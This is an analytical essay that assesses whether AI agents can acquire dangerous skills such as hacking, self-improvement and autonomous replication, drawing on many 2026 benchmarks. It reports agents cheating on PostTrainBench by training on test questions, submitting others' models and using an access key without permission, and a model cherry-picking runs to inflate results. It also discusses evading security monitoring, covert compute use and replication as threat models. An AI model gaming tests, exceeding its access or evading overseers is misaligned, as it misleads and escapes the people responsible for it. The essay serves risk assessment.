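Suppose hacking's loading on the general level is 0.76, roughly the lowest for any of the ten benchmarks in the study of 156 models. A model's general level would then account for 0.76², or 58%, of the variance in hacking scores. The remaining 42% corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.42, or about 0.65 times that of the scores themselves. So a tester who predicted a model's hacking score from its general level would still face about two-thirds of the spread they would face with no information.

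### From many models to one agent

Each row in the table is a different model, usually with different training, so the correlation between hacking and general ability describes how those models differ from one another. It doesn't show that a generally able agent can learn to hack whenever it needs to. For that, a single agent's hacking score would have to rise while it works.

The correlation could be almost perfect even if no skill helped with another. A developer might train every new model on ten separate sets of exercises, one for each of ten skills, and double the size of every set each time. Every score would rise with each release, so one factor would explain nearly all the variation between models, even though each skill came entirely from its own exercises. If the developer then left the hacking exercises out of the next model's training, that model could be hopeless at hacking while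 excelling at the other nine skills.

Scores can also rise together because larger models tend to be better at many things. In the analysis of 29 models, the comprehension factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of weights. But an agent that lacks a skill cannot add weights to itself partway through a task.

For the same reason, a weak correlation wouldn't prove that agents can't learn skills by themselves. Models' initial hacking scores might be unrelated to their general capability, but the more capable models might still learn much faster once they began to practise.

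Testing this requires following one agent over time, which Zero Energy did for the length of a run. GPT-5.6 Sol was a strong programmer and did well on many separate hacking exercises, but it failed every time it tried to combine those skills to take control of the network. OpenAI overcame this failure by training a new model, GPT-6 Astra. Astra worked out new techniques during its runs, which is evidence that it learned as it worked, but it was already an expert hacker when it started.

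## Can an agent teach itself a skill while it works?

To acquire a missing skill on demand, an agent has to learn it while working, even though its weights stay fixed.

An agent built on a frozen model can use the results of its earlier attempts, keep notes, and write a program for part of the job so that it doesn't have to work out the same steps again. It can also write a skill file that explains when and how to use the program. Another agent can load that file without any memory of the work behind it, so writing a skill file is the closest a frozen model comes to gaining a lasting new skill.

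### One cycle of learning

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, give an example from 3D graphics. An agent had to take a scene made of nested parts and export every part, and every group of parts, as a separate file. With only a generic skill file, it failed all its test runs. The learning cycle then went roughly like this:

1. An agent tried a practice task with the generic skill file. All 60 single parts came out right, but one group differed from the correct shape by 103, on a measure where the test allowed 0.0002.
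2. A second agent, running the same model, read the record of the attempt and diagnosed the error. The first agent's program had missed some of the nested parts and had ignored where each group sat in the scene.
3. The second agent rewrote the skill file, adding a corrected program and rules for using it. It also wrote down what result would show its diagnosis to be wrong.
4. It ran the new skill file on test tasks to get a score.
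5. A reviewer agent, which had not seen the reasoning behind the change, checked that the new program existed and worked as described.
6. The second agent compared the scores and reviews, and chose which version to keep.

The finished skill file passed all five final test runs. The cycle depends on the measurement in step 1. Without that measurement, the agent would have had 60 correct parts and no reason to suspect a problem.

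### Skill files that nobody has tested

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents do when they write skill files without this kind of testing. The benchmark's current version has 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and software engineering, and a program checks each result. Agents attempt the tasks with no skill files, with files written by human experts, or with files written by an agent.

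The agent-written condition takes two sessions. In the first, an agent reads the task and looks around the computer on which it will run. Its instructions are to write skill files and not to solve the task, and its only help is Anthropic's general guide to writing such files. In the second session, a fresh agent attempts the task with those files but without any of the first agent's reasoning. Li and colleagues ran this comparison on three agents:

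| Agent and model | No skill files | Expert-written | Agent-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% (+18.2) | 34.9% (−8.1) |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% (+19.7) | 35.5% (−11.3) |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% (+24.8) | 24.5% (−11.5) |

Expert-written files often help by naming the right method. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without skill files, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and they succeeded 1.9% of the time. Success rose to 68.5% with the experts' file, which named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that carry it out. The method is public, so it may well have been in the models' training data, but the agents didn't use it without the file.

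To find out why the agent-written files did worse than no files at all, Li and colleagues read the records of a dozen runs, most of them chosen because the conditions had produced very different results. In one task, the agent's file assumed a 3D scan was in millimetres, and two runs that relied on it reported a mass about a thousand times too large or too small. Li and colleagues later changed the test to accept millimetres as well, so the assumption may not have been a mistake. In another task, the first agent produced a correct answer but left it in a temporary folder, because it had been told not to solve the task, and used up the run writing its skill file. The clearest success came from a file that was effectively an answer key, because it listed the exact items the test would check.

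Ten of the 12 audited runs with Codex and Gemini CLI contain no sign that the agent opened the files. Unopened files can't have misled the agents, so the drops of about 11 points for these two agents don't measure how bad the files were. Some of the loss may come from running the conditions at different times. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that pass rates on the same benchmark shift from one batch of runs to another, even with the same skill file. The comparison is therefore good evidence that untested files don't help, but weaker evidence that they do harm.

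The average loss of only 1.3 points that Jiang and colleagues reported comes from the benchmark's first version, in which one agent wrote down a procedure and then solved the task in the same session. The agent still had everything it had learned while writing, and could depart from its instructions if they turned out to be bad. The newer design passes on only the files, which is probably the main reason for the larger loss, although the models and some of the tasks also changed.

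A similar single-session experiment in investment management also found almost no effect. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) scored agents between 0 and 1 on tasks such as building a portfolio and testing it against a market crash. Excluding one model that failed every task, agents averaged 0.366 without skill files and 0.371 when they wrote their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing the files roughly doubled the tokens used in a typical attempt. Expert-written files raised the average to 0.528, but they came with working programs that the other agents lacked, so part of this gain came from better tools.

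### What testing adds

Tao and colleagues got the opposite result from SkillsBench on nearly the same tasks. Their agents wrote skill files, then tested and revised them, producing at most four new drafts per file. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 60.7% of attempts with these files, 56.4% with expert-written files and 45.5% with none. The use of a newer model doesn't explain the gain, because the same model scored 42.9% when it simply wrote its own files before each task.

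The procedure for improving skill files was also in a skill file, and Tao and colleagues let the agents improve that file too. When they didn't, the score was 55.9%. So about two-thirds of the gain over having no skill files came from testing and revising the other files, and the rest came from improving the procedure.

Extra drafts also helped, with success on a selection of tasks rising from 12.5% without skill files to 47.5% after one draft and 82.5% after eight. Tao and colleagues chose tasks on which their method already worked well, so the typical gain would be smaller. Better evidence of real learning comes from 19 tasks that the model never solved alone or with expert-written files. With the tested files, it succeeded in 30.5% of attempts at these tasks.

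However, these agents had better feedback than someone learning a skill alone would usually get. For the practice tasks, they could read the test results, the tests' source code and the reference solutions. In the 3D example, the second agent found the error partly by reading the program that had generated the correct answer.

The results also varied widely by field. In mathematics, the tested files raised success from 36% to 92%. In cybersecurity, the most relevant field here, success was 51.4% with or without them, but 68.6% with expert-written files. These figures are rough because there were only five mathematics tasks and seven cybersecurity tasks. But when Tao and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, success in cybersecurity was again higher with expert-written files, at 74.3% compared with 62.9%.

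An agent can also write its own tests. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes skill files as it needs them. If a file comes with code and tests, the system won't save it until the code passes. On 75 SkillsBench tasks, the agent scored 46.95% without skill files, 53.42% with its own and 59.67% with expert-written ones, so its own files gave about half the benefit of the experts'. Lin and colleagues also report that the agent's files scored higher than the experts', 85.24% to 81.17%, but this comparison covers only a subset of tasks that the system had handled successfully.

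Tests that an agent writes for itself can catch a program that crashes, but they are much less likely to catch a false assumption. An agent that wrongly assumes a scan is in millimetres will probably write a test based on millimetres too. This may be one reason Lin and colleagues' agent gained less than Tao and colleagues' agents, although the two experiments used different models.

The files that Lin and colleagues' agent wrote were also useful to another agent, Hermes, which scored 51.90% with them and 48.02% with expert-written files. This supports Greenblatt's point that one AI system could learn something and pass it on to all the others. An agent lacking a skill may therefore only need to find a file that another agent has already tested.

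### Rewriting without feedback

Guo and colleagues removed all feedback. They gave six models skill files written by experts and told them to find problems and improve the text. The models did this thirty times without attempting a task or seeing any result, then worked as agents with the files they had rewritten. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell by 7.1 points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 points after the thirtieth, to 25.7%. Every model got worse, including GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

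Guo and colleagues examined what the models were removing by asking each one to write ten skill files of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. They then split the experts' files into items and checked how many of the model's ten files contained each item. After thirty rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten files had survived, but only 23.1% of the items found in none. The models had therefore lost most of the information that only the experts had supplied.

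This loss caused much of the decline. When Guo and colleagues restored the lost items that the models never wrote for themselves, the pass rate recovered by 8.8 points, compared with only 4.4 points when they restored the other lost items. This is a problem for an agent trying to gain a missing skill by thinking harder about it, because its own rewriting tends to remove the very knowledge it lacks.

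Another model can sometimes make up for missing feedback. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a strong model, Kimi-K3, rewrite skill files for three weaker models. Kimi-K3 saw no records of the weaker models' attempts, yet their average score rose from 0.294 to 0.387. The average fell to 0.271 when the weaker models rewrote the files themselves. But Kimi-K3 did have some indirect feedback, from a guide that Yang and colleagues had based on the weaker models' earlier failures.

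Their study also shows that feedback isn't always enough. Seven models revised their own skill files over five rounds, using the records and test results of their previous attempts. These revisions helped little and unevenly without the guide, but the models finished 2.0 to 5.1 points higher with it. When weak models failed despite having an expert-written file, they broke a requirement stated in that file in 86% of the failed runs.

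### Learning a board game by playing it

Most tasks in these experiments give a clear pass or fail. Feedback on many real skills is slower and more confusing, and Epoch AI built a test called EBR-bench to see whether agents can still learn from that kind of feedback. The agents play *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part used in the test has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. In the first version of the test, agents played it 10 or 30 times. Only the last fifth of the games counted, so agents could use the earlier ones to experiment and take notes.

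Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found no improvement in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.1 Pro over 30 games. All three stayed far below the level of an experienced human player, who had recently achieved 20 of the 21 objectives.

The agents played carelessly and hardly experimented, though feedback was available. In this game, fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The expert took about 0.6 fatigue per round and random play took 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, so they had about half as many rounds per day as the expert. The strongest deck can score perhaps twice as much as the weakest, but the agents kept choosing similar decks even when a bad result carried no penalty.

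The newest models do much better. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, as it stood on 4 December, reports that leading models now score above the median human on average and sometimes match the best human. The human scores come from 13 people Epoch AI paid to play for up to 60 hours each.

A high score doesn't prove that a model has learned anything, since it may simply have been better from the start. Epoch AI therefore calculates a learning score:

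learning score = best of the last two games out of ten − best of two games with no practice

In July, models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a learning score of 5 objectives in one version of the experiment, and other leading models scored 2 to 3. The amount learned is modest, and the improvement came from new models, but a deployed agent can now gain more from practice than its predecessors could.

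GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that lists updates to the benchmark. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players avoid the planning that the test is meant to measure, though the best human player had used it too. For safety, it hardly matters whether an agent reaches a dangerous result by broad mastery or by one trick.

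EBR-bench may also underestimate how well agents can learn. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, and recommended making the agents reorganise the notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure, but it agreed that a different design could bring out more learning.

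### Faster feedback in ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are much smaller than *Earthborne Rangers*, and the player soon sees whether a move has helped. People can solve all of them. When the test came out, the best AI model scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* now lists November scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2.

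Efficiency also improved. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra, when it kept its private reasoning between moves, needed on average 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person. So, measured by number of moves, the best agents now learn at least as efficiently as people in small worlds with quick feedback.

Smaller models are still very poor at teaching themselves a skill while they work. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver works out a rule from a few supplied examples. On ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to explore to get any examples, it scored 2.6%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.8% on the same two tests. A model that reasons well about evidence may still be poor at collecting it, so we can't infer much about whether a model could learn by itself from a test that supplies all the evidence.

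How an agent remembers also matters. The harness that held Astra back in these games carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep, so those notes must have left out much of what it had worked out. An agent on a job lasting weeks would depend much more on its notes, because it can't keep all its reasoning in context.

### Would a dangerous skill give the same feedback?

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the quality of the test. Suppose that each draft of a skill file has a 30% chance of being good. An agent that writes one draft and hopes for the best has a good file 30% of the time. Writing more drafts doesn't help if it can't tell them apart. Now suppose it has a test that passes every good draft and also passes a share f of the bad ones. The chance that a draft which passes is good is:

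0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7f)

If the test passes 5% of bad drafts, about 90% of the drafts that pass are good. If it passes half of them, only 46% are good, and the agent will be wrong about most of the files it believes it has tested.

An agent learning to break into computers can often get the better kind of test by practising on its own machines. It may also have worked solutions, because researchers publish exploits for many old flaws. The poor cybersecurity result in Tao and colleagues' experiment is therefore surprising, and seven tasks are too few to show why it happened. On Zero Energy, Astra had no reference solution but made good use of feedback from the network, where each command either worked or didn't.

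Avoiding detection is harder to practise, which may be why Irregular found so little improvement in it. An agent can install monitoring software on its own machine and check whether its actions set off an alarm, but a real security team may use different software or notice something the software misses. Many methods that pass the agent's test could therefore fail in practice.

For some skills, an agent can get reliable feedback only from the real target. An agent learning to deceive a particular bank's staff can be certain that an approach works only by trying it on them, but every failure might alert the bank. If each failed attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the agent, and it needs 30 failures to learn, it has about a one in five chance of finishing unnoticed. In Skill∞ and EBR-bench, failed attempts used up time and computing power but had no other consequences for the agents.

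People also set up the practice in all these experiments. An agent acquiring a skill on demand would have to notice what it lacked and arrange useful practice for itself. The narrow range of decks in the July version of EBR-bench suggests that models were bad at this then, but Astra's exploration of the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that the best models have since improved.

None of these agents practised for weeks, as a person learning a trade would. Ten games of *Earthborne Rangers* would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, and Tao and colleagues' agents normally stopped after four drafts. Longer practice might let small gains build up, or it might fill an agent's notes with mistakes it never corrects. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games and dropped them as a standard experiment in September because they cost much more and had little effect. It began those runs when models hardly learned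 from ten games, so they are weak evidence about what a model like Opus 5.5 could learn in a month of practice.

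## Can an agent train a missing skill into a model?

Notes and skill files don't change a model's weights. An agent with enough computing power could instead train the missing skill into a model, then use that model as a tool or as its own replacement. Bostrom's argument relies heavily on this route, because training better models is a large part of what he calls intelligence amplification.

### A training run from start to finish

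To post-train a model, someone chooses a target and a way to measure it, gathers or generates examples, trains the model on them, measures the result and tries again with better data or settings. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) leaves this whole cycle to agents. Each agent gets a small base model, one test on which to improve it, internet access, and ten hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training, but no training data or starter code.

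In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach programming to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with about four billion weights:

1. The agent measured the untrained model, which solved none of 20 sample problems.
2. It searched the web for a public set of programming exercises, and wrote a filter to remove any that appeared in the test.
3. It started training on 203,178 examples. Almost six hours later the run hit a time limit, only 38% complete.
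4. With under four hours left, it cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished a run. The new model wouldn't load because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file. The model then solved 28.7% of the problems.
5. In the last 48 minutes it trained again, on 30,000 examples, and reached 37.3%.

The agent's usage fees came to $4.62, and ten hours on a rented H100 costs up to about $30. The score is only about half the 71.5% that the makers' own post-trained versions of such models average on this test. But the agent diagnosed two failures and recovered from both without help.

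### What the scores measure

The full benchmark pairs four base models with seven tests. In March 2026, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models without further training and 51.1% for the makers' own versions.

These averages give each test i a weight proportional to

1 / (mᵢ − bᵢ)

where mᵢ is the score of the makers' versions and bᵢ is the score of the untrained models. The weights have a convenient consequence. If we take an agent's average, subtract 7.5 and divide by the makers' total gain of 43.6, we get the plain average, over the seven tests, of the share of the makers' gain that the agent achieved. For Opus 4.6 this share is 36%.

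Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), a paper from several Chinese universities and Alibaba, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.2%, achieving 66% of the makers' gain. The paper's own system, a team of agents running the Chinese model GLM-5.2, scored 39.0%, achieving 72% of the gain.

| Skill tested | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | TrainExplorer | Makers' versions |
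|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 64.0 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 69.5 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 30.1 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 70.2 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
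| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

The untrained models already had some of the "missing" skill, as the second column of scores shows. A few worked examples in the prompt raise the average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, largely because untrained models often answer correctly but in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect an agent could reach roughly 30% mainly by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. The gains from training in programming and school mathematics go well beyond what examples in the prompt achieve. The gains in science are small, given that guessing would score 25%.

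Agents beat the makers mainly at function calling, where a model has to write a software command with exactly the right details. In March, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on this test, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also got SmolLM3-3B, another small model, to 91%, compared with 84% for its maker's version. An agent won in science too, by 33% to 31%, but that gap is about nine questions out of 448 and may be luck. Google had to make its model good at conversation, reasoning, safety and much else, while the agent trained for only one test, as it would when adding a single missing skill.

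Some agents broke the rules by training on test questions, submitting a model someone else had trained, or using an access key without permission.

### Help from other people's experience

Better procedures can raise an agent's score without a better model. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents scripts and instructions based on what human engineers have learned about preparing data, training, testing and keeping records. The average score rose from 23.2% to 26.9% for GPT-5.4 and from 12.1% to 19.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker Chinese model.

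The gain for GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret because the agent's unaided scores differ between studies by more than the help seems to add. Rank and colleagues measured 20.2% without this help, while *TrainExplorer* reports 19.0%. DeepSeek's gain of over seven points is more convincing. Incomplete help could also lower scores. When Yu and colleagues removed only the training procedures, GPT-5.4's score on one base model fell from 32.6% to 20.2%, below the 26.7% it achieved with no procedures at all.

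Without guidance, agents also stick to one method. In the March experiments, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers, and only the Claude agents ever added reinforcement learning. TrainExplorer counters this by giving agents a library of more than 300 research papers and requiring each new experiment to change only one component, so that they can tell which change affected the result. Agents using TrainExplorer switched strategy 37.5% of the time and scored 39.0%, compared with 9.5% and 31.7% for Claude Code running GLM-5.2 without these aids.

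People assembled that library, much as experts wrote the most useful skill files. But the papers are mostly public, and an agent with internet access could read them. The agents in these tests seem to have been limited more by not being in the habit of looking for better methods than by being unable to find them.

### Inventing a training method

PostTrainBench rewards good use of known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to devise a new training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time, 300 times the PostTrainBench allowance. Epoch AI used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, as a comparison. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this technique, and neither could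 go online.

Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But it made training slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and excluded gains made outside the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method made no real difference.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above average even when the method does nothing. An agent that picks its results this way could train a useless hacking model and believe it had succeeded.

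Newer models did better, although the human method was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble both inventing a method and carrying out a known one. Because Astra worked partly from memory, its ability to invent training methods remains largely untested.

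Open-ended research requires still more, because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, chips for experiments and full internet access. It completed all the engineering without help, but the graders rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

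The agents' first ideas closely resembled the authors' own. The agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and no review recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both runs ended with more than half of the usage budget unused. GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried one of the questions in a different harness, failed in much the same ways.

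Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the work. The team also includes Narayanan, who views AI as a normal technology, and the results fit that view. Still, the scores are far too low to count as a near miss, and Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews for others to examine.

### The NanoGPT speed record

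A public competition shows how training methods improve over a longer period. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard on eight H100s as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to less than a minute and a half, a factor of about 31. On a rough classification, this speedup is the product of a factor of 6.7 from ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from adaptations of existing ideas, and 1.6 from ideas that originated in the competition, so most of the progress came from applying existing knowledge.

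Only four of the records credit an AI agent, always alongside a person, and none of the four contained a deep new idea. With so few cases, this may just be because deep ideas are also rare in recent human records.

Agents working alone have made modest progress. Human contestants need very roughly $2,500 of labour to cut training time by 1%. In long runs that started from a March 2026 record, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found only apparent improvements that disappeared on re-testing, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found real ones. But people became better value than the agent at a budget of at most about $3,000, which would buy a 1.2% cut from human contestants. Beyond that budget, agents ran out of useful ideas faster than people did.

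The AI company Prime Intellect later tried newer models, including Fable 5, without internet access. It found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the techniques that worked resembled ones already in the literature.

The most favourable evidence comes from an Anthropic study described in The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds*. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of a model, one at a time. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, and kept whatever raised the score. The best method beat what experienced researchers had proposed, on average within six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour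 in usage fees, compared with $150 for a person. Anthropic found that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

Differences between the tasks may explain why this result seemingly conflicts with Epoch AI's. Anthropic's agents could test an idea in half an hour against a clear score, and their results were compared with researchers' proposals. Epoch AI's agents had to beat a strong existing method and match a technique already good enough to publish. Agents seem able to outdo people when they can test many ideas quickly and keep the best ones, even if none of the ideas is very original.

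### Figures from AI companies

AI companies report much more success with automated research than these tests suggest. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

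According to The Decoder, OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. This is the closest real case to an agent training a missing skill into a model, since OpenAI then sold Luna. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that Luna's 81-page system card doesn't mention Sol's contribution, so it's difficult to judge how much people helped.

In June, Anthropic said that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of research, The Decoder reports. But AISI's *Technical primer*, from 30 November, says that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Both could be true, because a count of decisions gives them all the same weight, and an agent may make many small choices, such as which setting to try next, for every large one that a person makes.

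The companies' figures and the independent tests can be reconciled in a similar way, because an agent that rarely finishes a long project alone can still be very useful to a company. Suppose a project has ten tasks that each take a person three hours, and an agent completes each task 46% of the time. If failures were independent and nobody could repair them, the agent would finish the project about once in 2,400 attempts. A human researcher who can tell which tasks failed would need to redo only five or six of them, saving almost 14 of the 30 hours, minus the time spent checking.

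Real agents can retry, so the calculation underestimates them when failures are obvious. It is more accurate for research, because the agents in the independent tests often failed to recognise a bad result or didn't know what to do about it. Company researchers supply that judgement, and they can also learn which tasks to give an agent and which to do themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were contributing across many stages of research by August but rarely did high-level planning.

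Better models make this partnership faster. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people used either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 to speed up a program for training models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it measures the difference between the two models, not the total benefit of either. It also can't show what Fable 5 would have done without the people.

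### What a missing skill needs

Most dangerous skills, including advanced hacking, are skills that some people already have. To train such a skill into a model, an agent needs a suitable open model, examples or a practice environment, a reliable measure of success, and the ability to use public training methods competently. It doesn't need to invent a new kind of training. PostTrainBench tests this sort of work, and within a year agents have gone from achieving 36% of the makers' gain to about 70%. Agents' poor results at inventing methods are therefore less reassuring than they appear.

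Even so, PostTrainBench is easier than acquiring a missing skill in one important respect. Claude Opus 4.5 was already a far better programmer than the small model it was training, so it could recognise good exercises, spot mistakes and, if necessary, write examples itself. An agent that lacks the skill can't simply write correct examples. All seven tests cover things that leading agents do reasonably well, so they mainly show that an agent can pass on a skill it already has.

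The agent could look for published examples, or it could have a model attempt the task many times, keep the attempts that pass a check, and train on those. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, collecting N successes takes about N/p attempts. Collecting 2,000 successes would therefore take about 20,000 attempts when p is 10%, and about two million when p is 0.1%. If p is zero, the agent first has to find easier exercises that lead up to the real task.

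There is some evidence that a model can become more capable than the model that teaches it. Kirgis and colleagues list an experiment by Wen and others in which agents working in parallel improved the training of a stronger model supervised by a weaker one, and outperformed humans in a limited comparison. But people had chosen the problem and supplied an automatic score, and an agent learning to avoid detection would have no such ready-made score.

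New training methods would matter for a skill that nobody has, or one that existing methods can't teach from the data available. They also matter more for self-improvement. Training one skill into a small model doesn't improve the agent that does the training. To build a better successor, a leading agent would need to match its developer's work across a very wide range of skills and then exceed it, through a better method or more computing power. When agents train models with only a few billion weights, their all-round results still fall well short of those achieved by the models' developers.

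Experiments with repeated improvement are still modest. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that slightly improved a model with 30 billion weights over four rounds, using the results of each round to plan the next. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist quoted in the article, dismisses the idea that such systems will produce better and better AIs by themselves, because they depend on human expertise and computing hardware. That is true of these experiments, but those dependencies could shrink as agents do more of the research.

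In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol "High" for hacking and biology but below that threshold for self-improvement. The anonymous blogger therandomarchivist says in *2027* that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for self-improvement in November. If that is right, OpenAI judged that this skill, too, had grown substantially within a few months, but through the company's own development of new models. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no publicly disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

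So general competence hasn't automatically led to self-improvement. The models that failed Epoch AI's test were excellent programmers but were weak at judging results, dropping bad ideas and finding better ones. These skills may be parts of general competence that models are slow to acquire, or they may need separate training. The tests can't show which explanation is right.

### Who provides the computing power

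A single PostTrainBench run is so cheap that cost would hardly limit an agent with access to money. But a model with four billion weights is probably too weak for difficult hacking, no matter how well an agent trains it. The computation for training rises roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so the same run on a model 100 times larger would cost about $3,000. It would also need many chips working together, which makes the engineering harder.

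Generating the practice attempts could cost far more than the training itself. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, a long attempt at one of AISI's hacking ranges costs roughly $1.19. At that price, 20,000 attempts cost about $24,000 and two million cost about $2.4 million. Shorter exercises would cost less, but an agent that starts with a very low success rate might not be able to afford enough attempts, even though the training would eventually work.

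An AI company can refuse to give its own agents chips for training, but it has good reasons to give them generous access. OpenAI's agents already launch training runs as part of their work, and in October the heaviest-using tenth of its researchers each used at least $23,000 worth of AI a day at list prices. A $30 training run would add very little to that. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies don't systematically report how much computing power they devote to AI-directed experiments, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limits are.

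Limited computing power may still slow the research itself. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI sees it as a possible constraint that could matter more as agents remove other bottlenecks. It matters much more for an agent trying to build its own successor than for one trying to make a narrow tool, because a developer would notice the loss of a large cluster far sooner than the loss of one chip for an evening.

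Outside the company, an agent would have to rent its own chips and start from an open model. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, expects that within two years AI systems will be able to choose an objective, find an open model and train it for that objective without help. PostTrainBench already tests much of the technical work, but people provide the objective, the model and the chip.

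## Autonomous replication: does it follow from general competence?

To replicate autonomously, an agent has to obtain resources, copy its weights to other computers and keep the copies running, all without human help. The problems are practical as well as technical, since an agent that rents its own chips needs money and an account, and more of both for each copy. Few customers would pay for a model that can replicate itself, so developers have little reason to train the skill deliberately. If models become good at it anyway, that is evidence that a dangerous skill can follow from general competence.

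### The tests of 2023

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, tested the leading models of 2023 for the ability to replicate autonomously. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues called this ability "autonomous replication and adaptation". A system has it if it can make money, use the money to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another. The definition doesn't require an agent to steal its weights from its developer, because Kinniment and colleagues also wanted to cover weights that somebody else had leaked or stolen.

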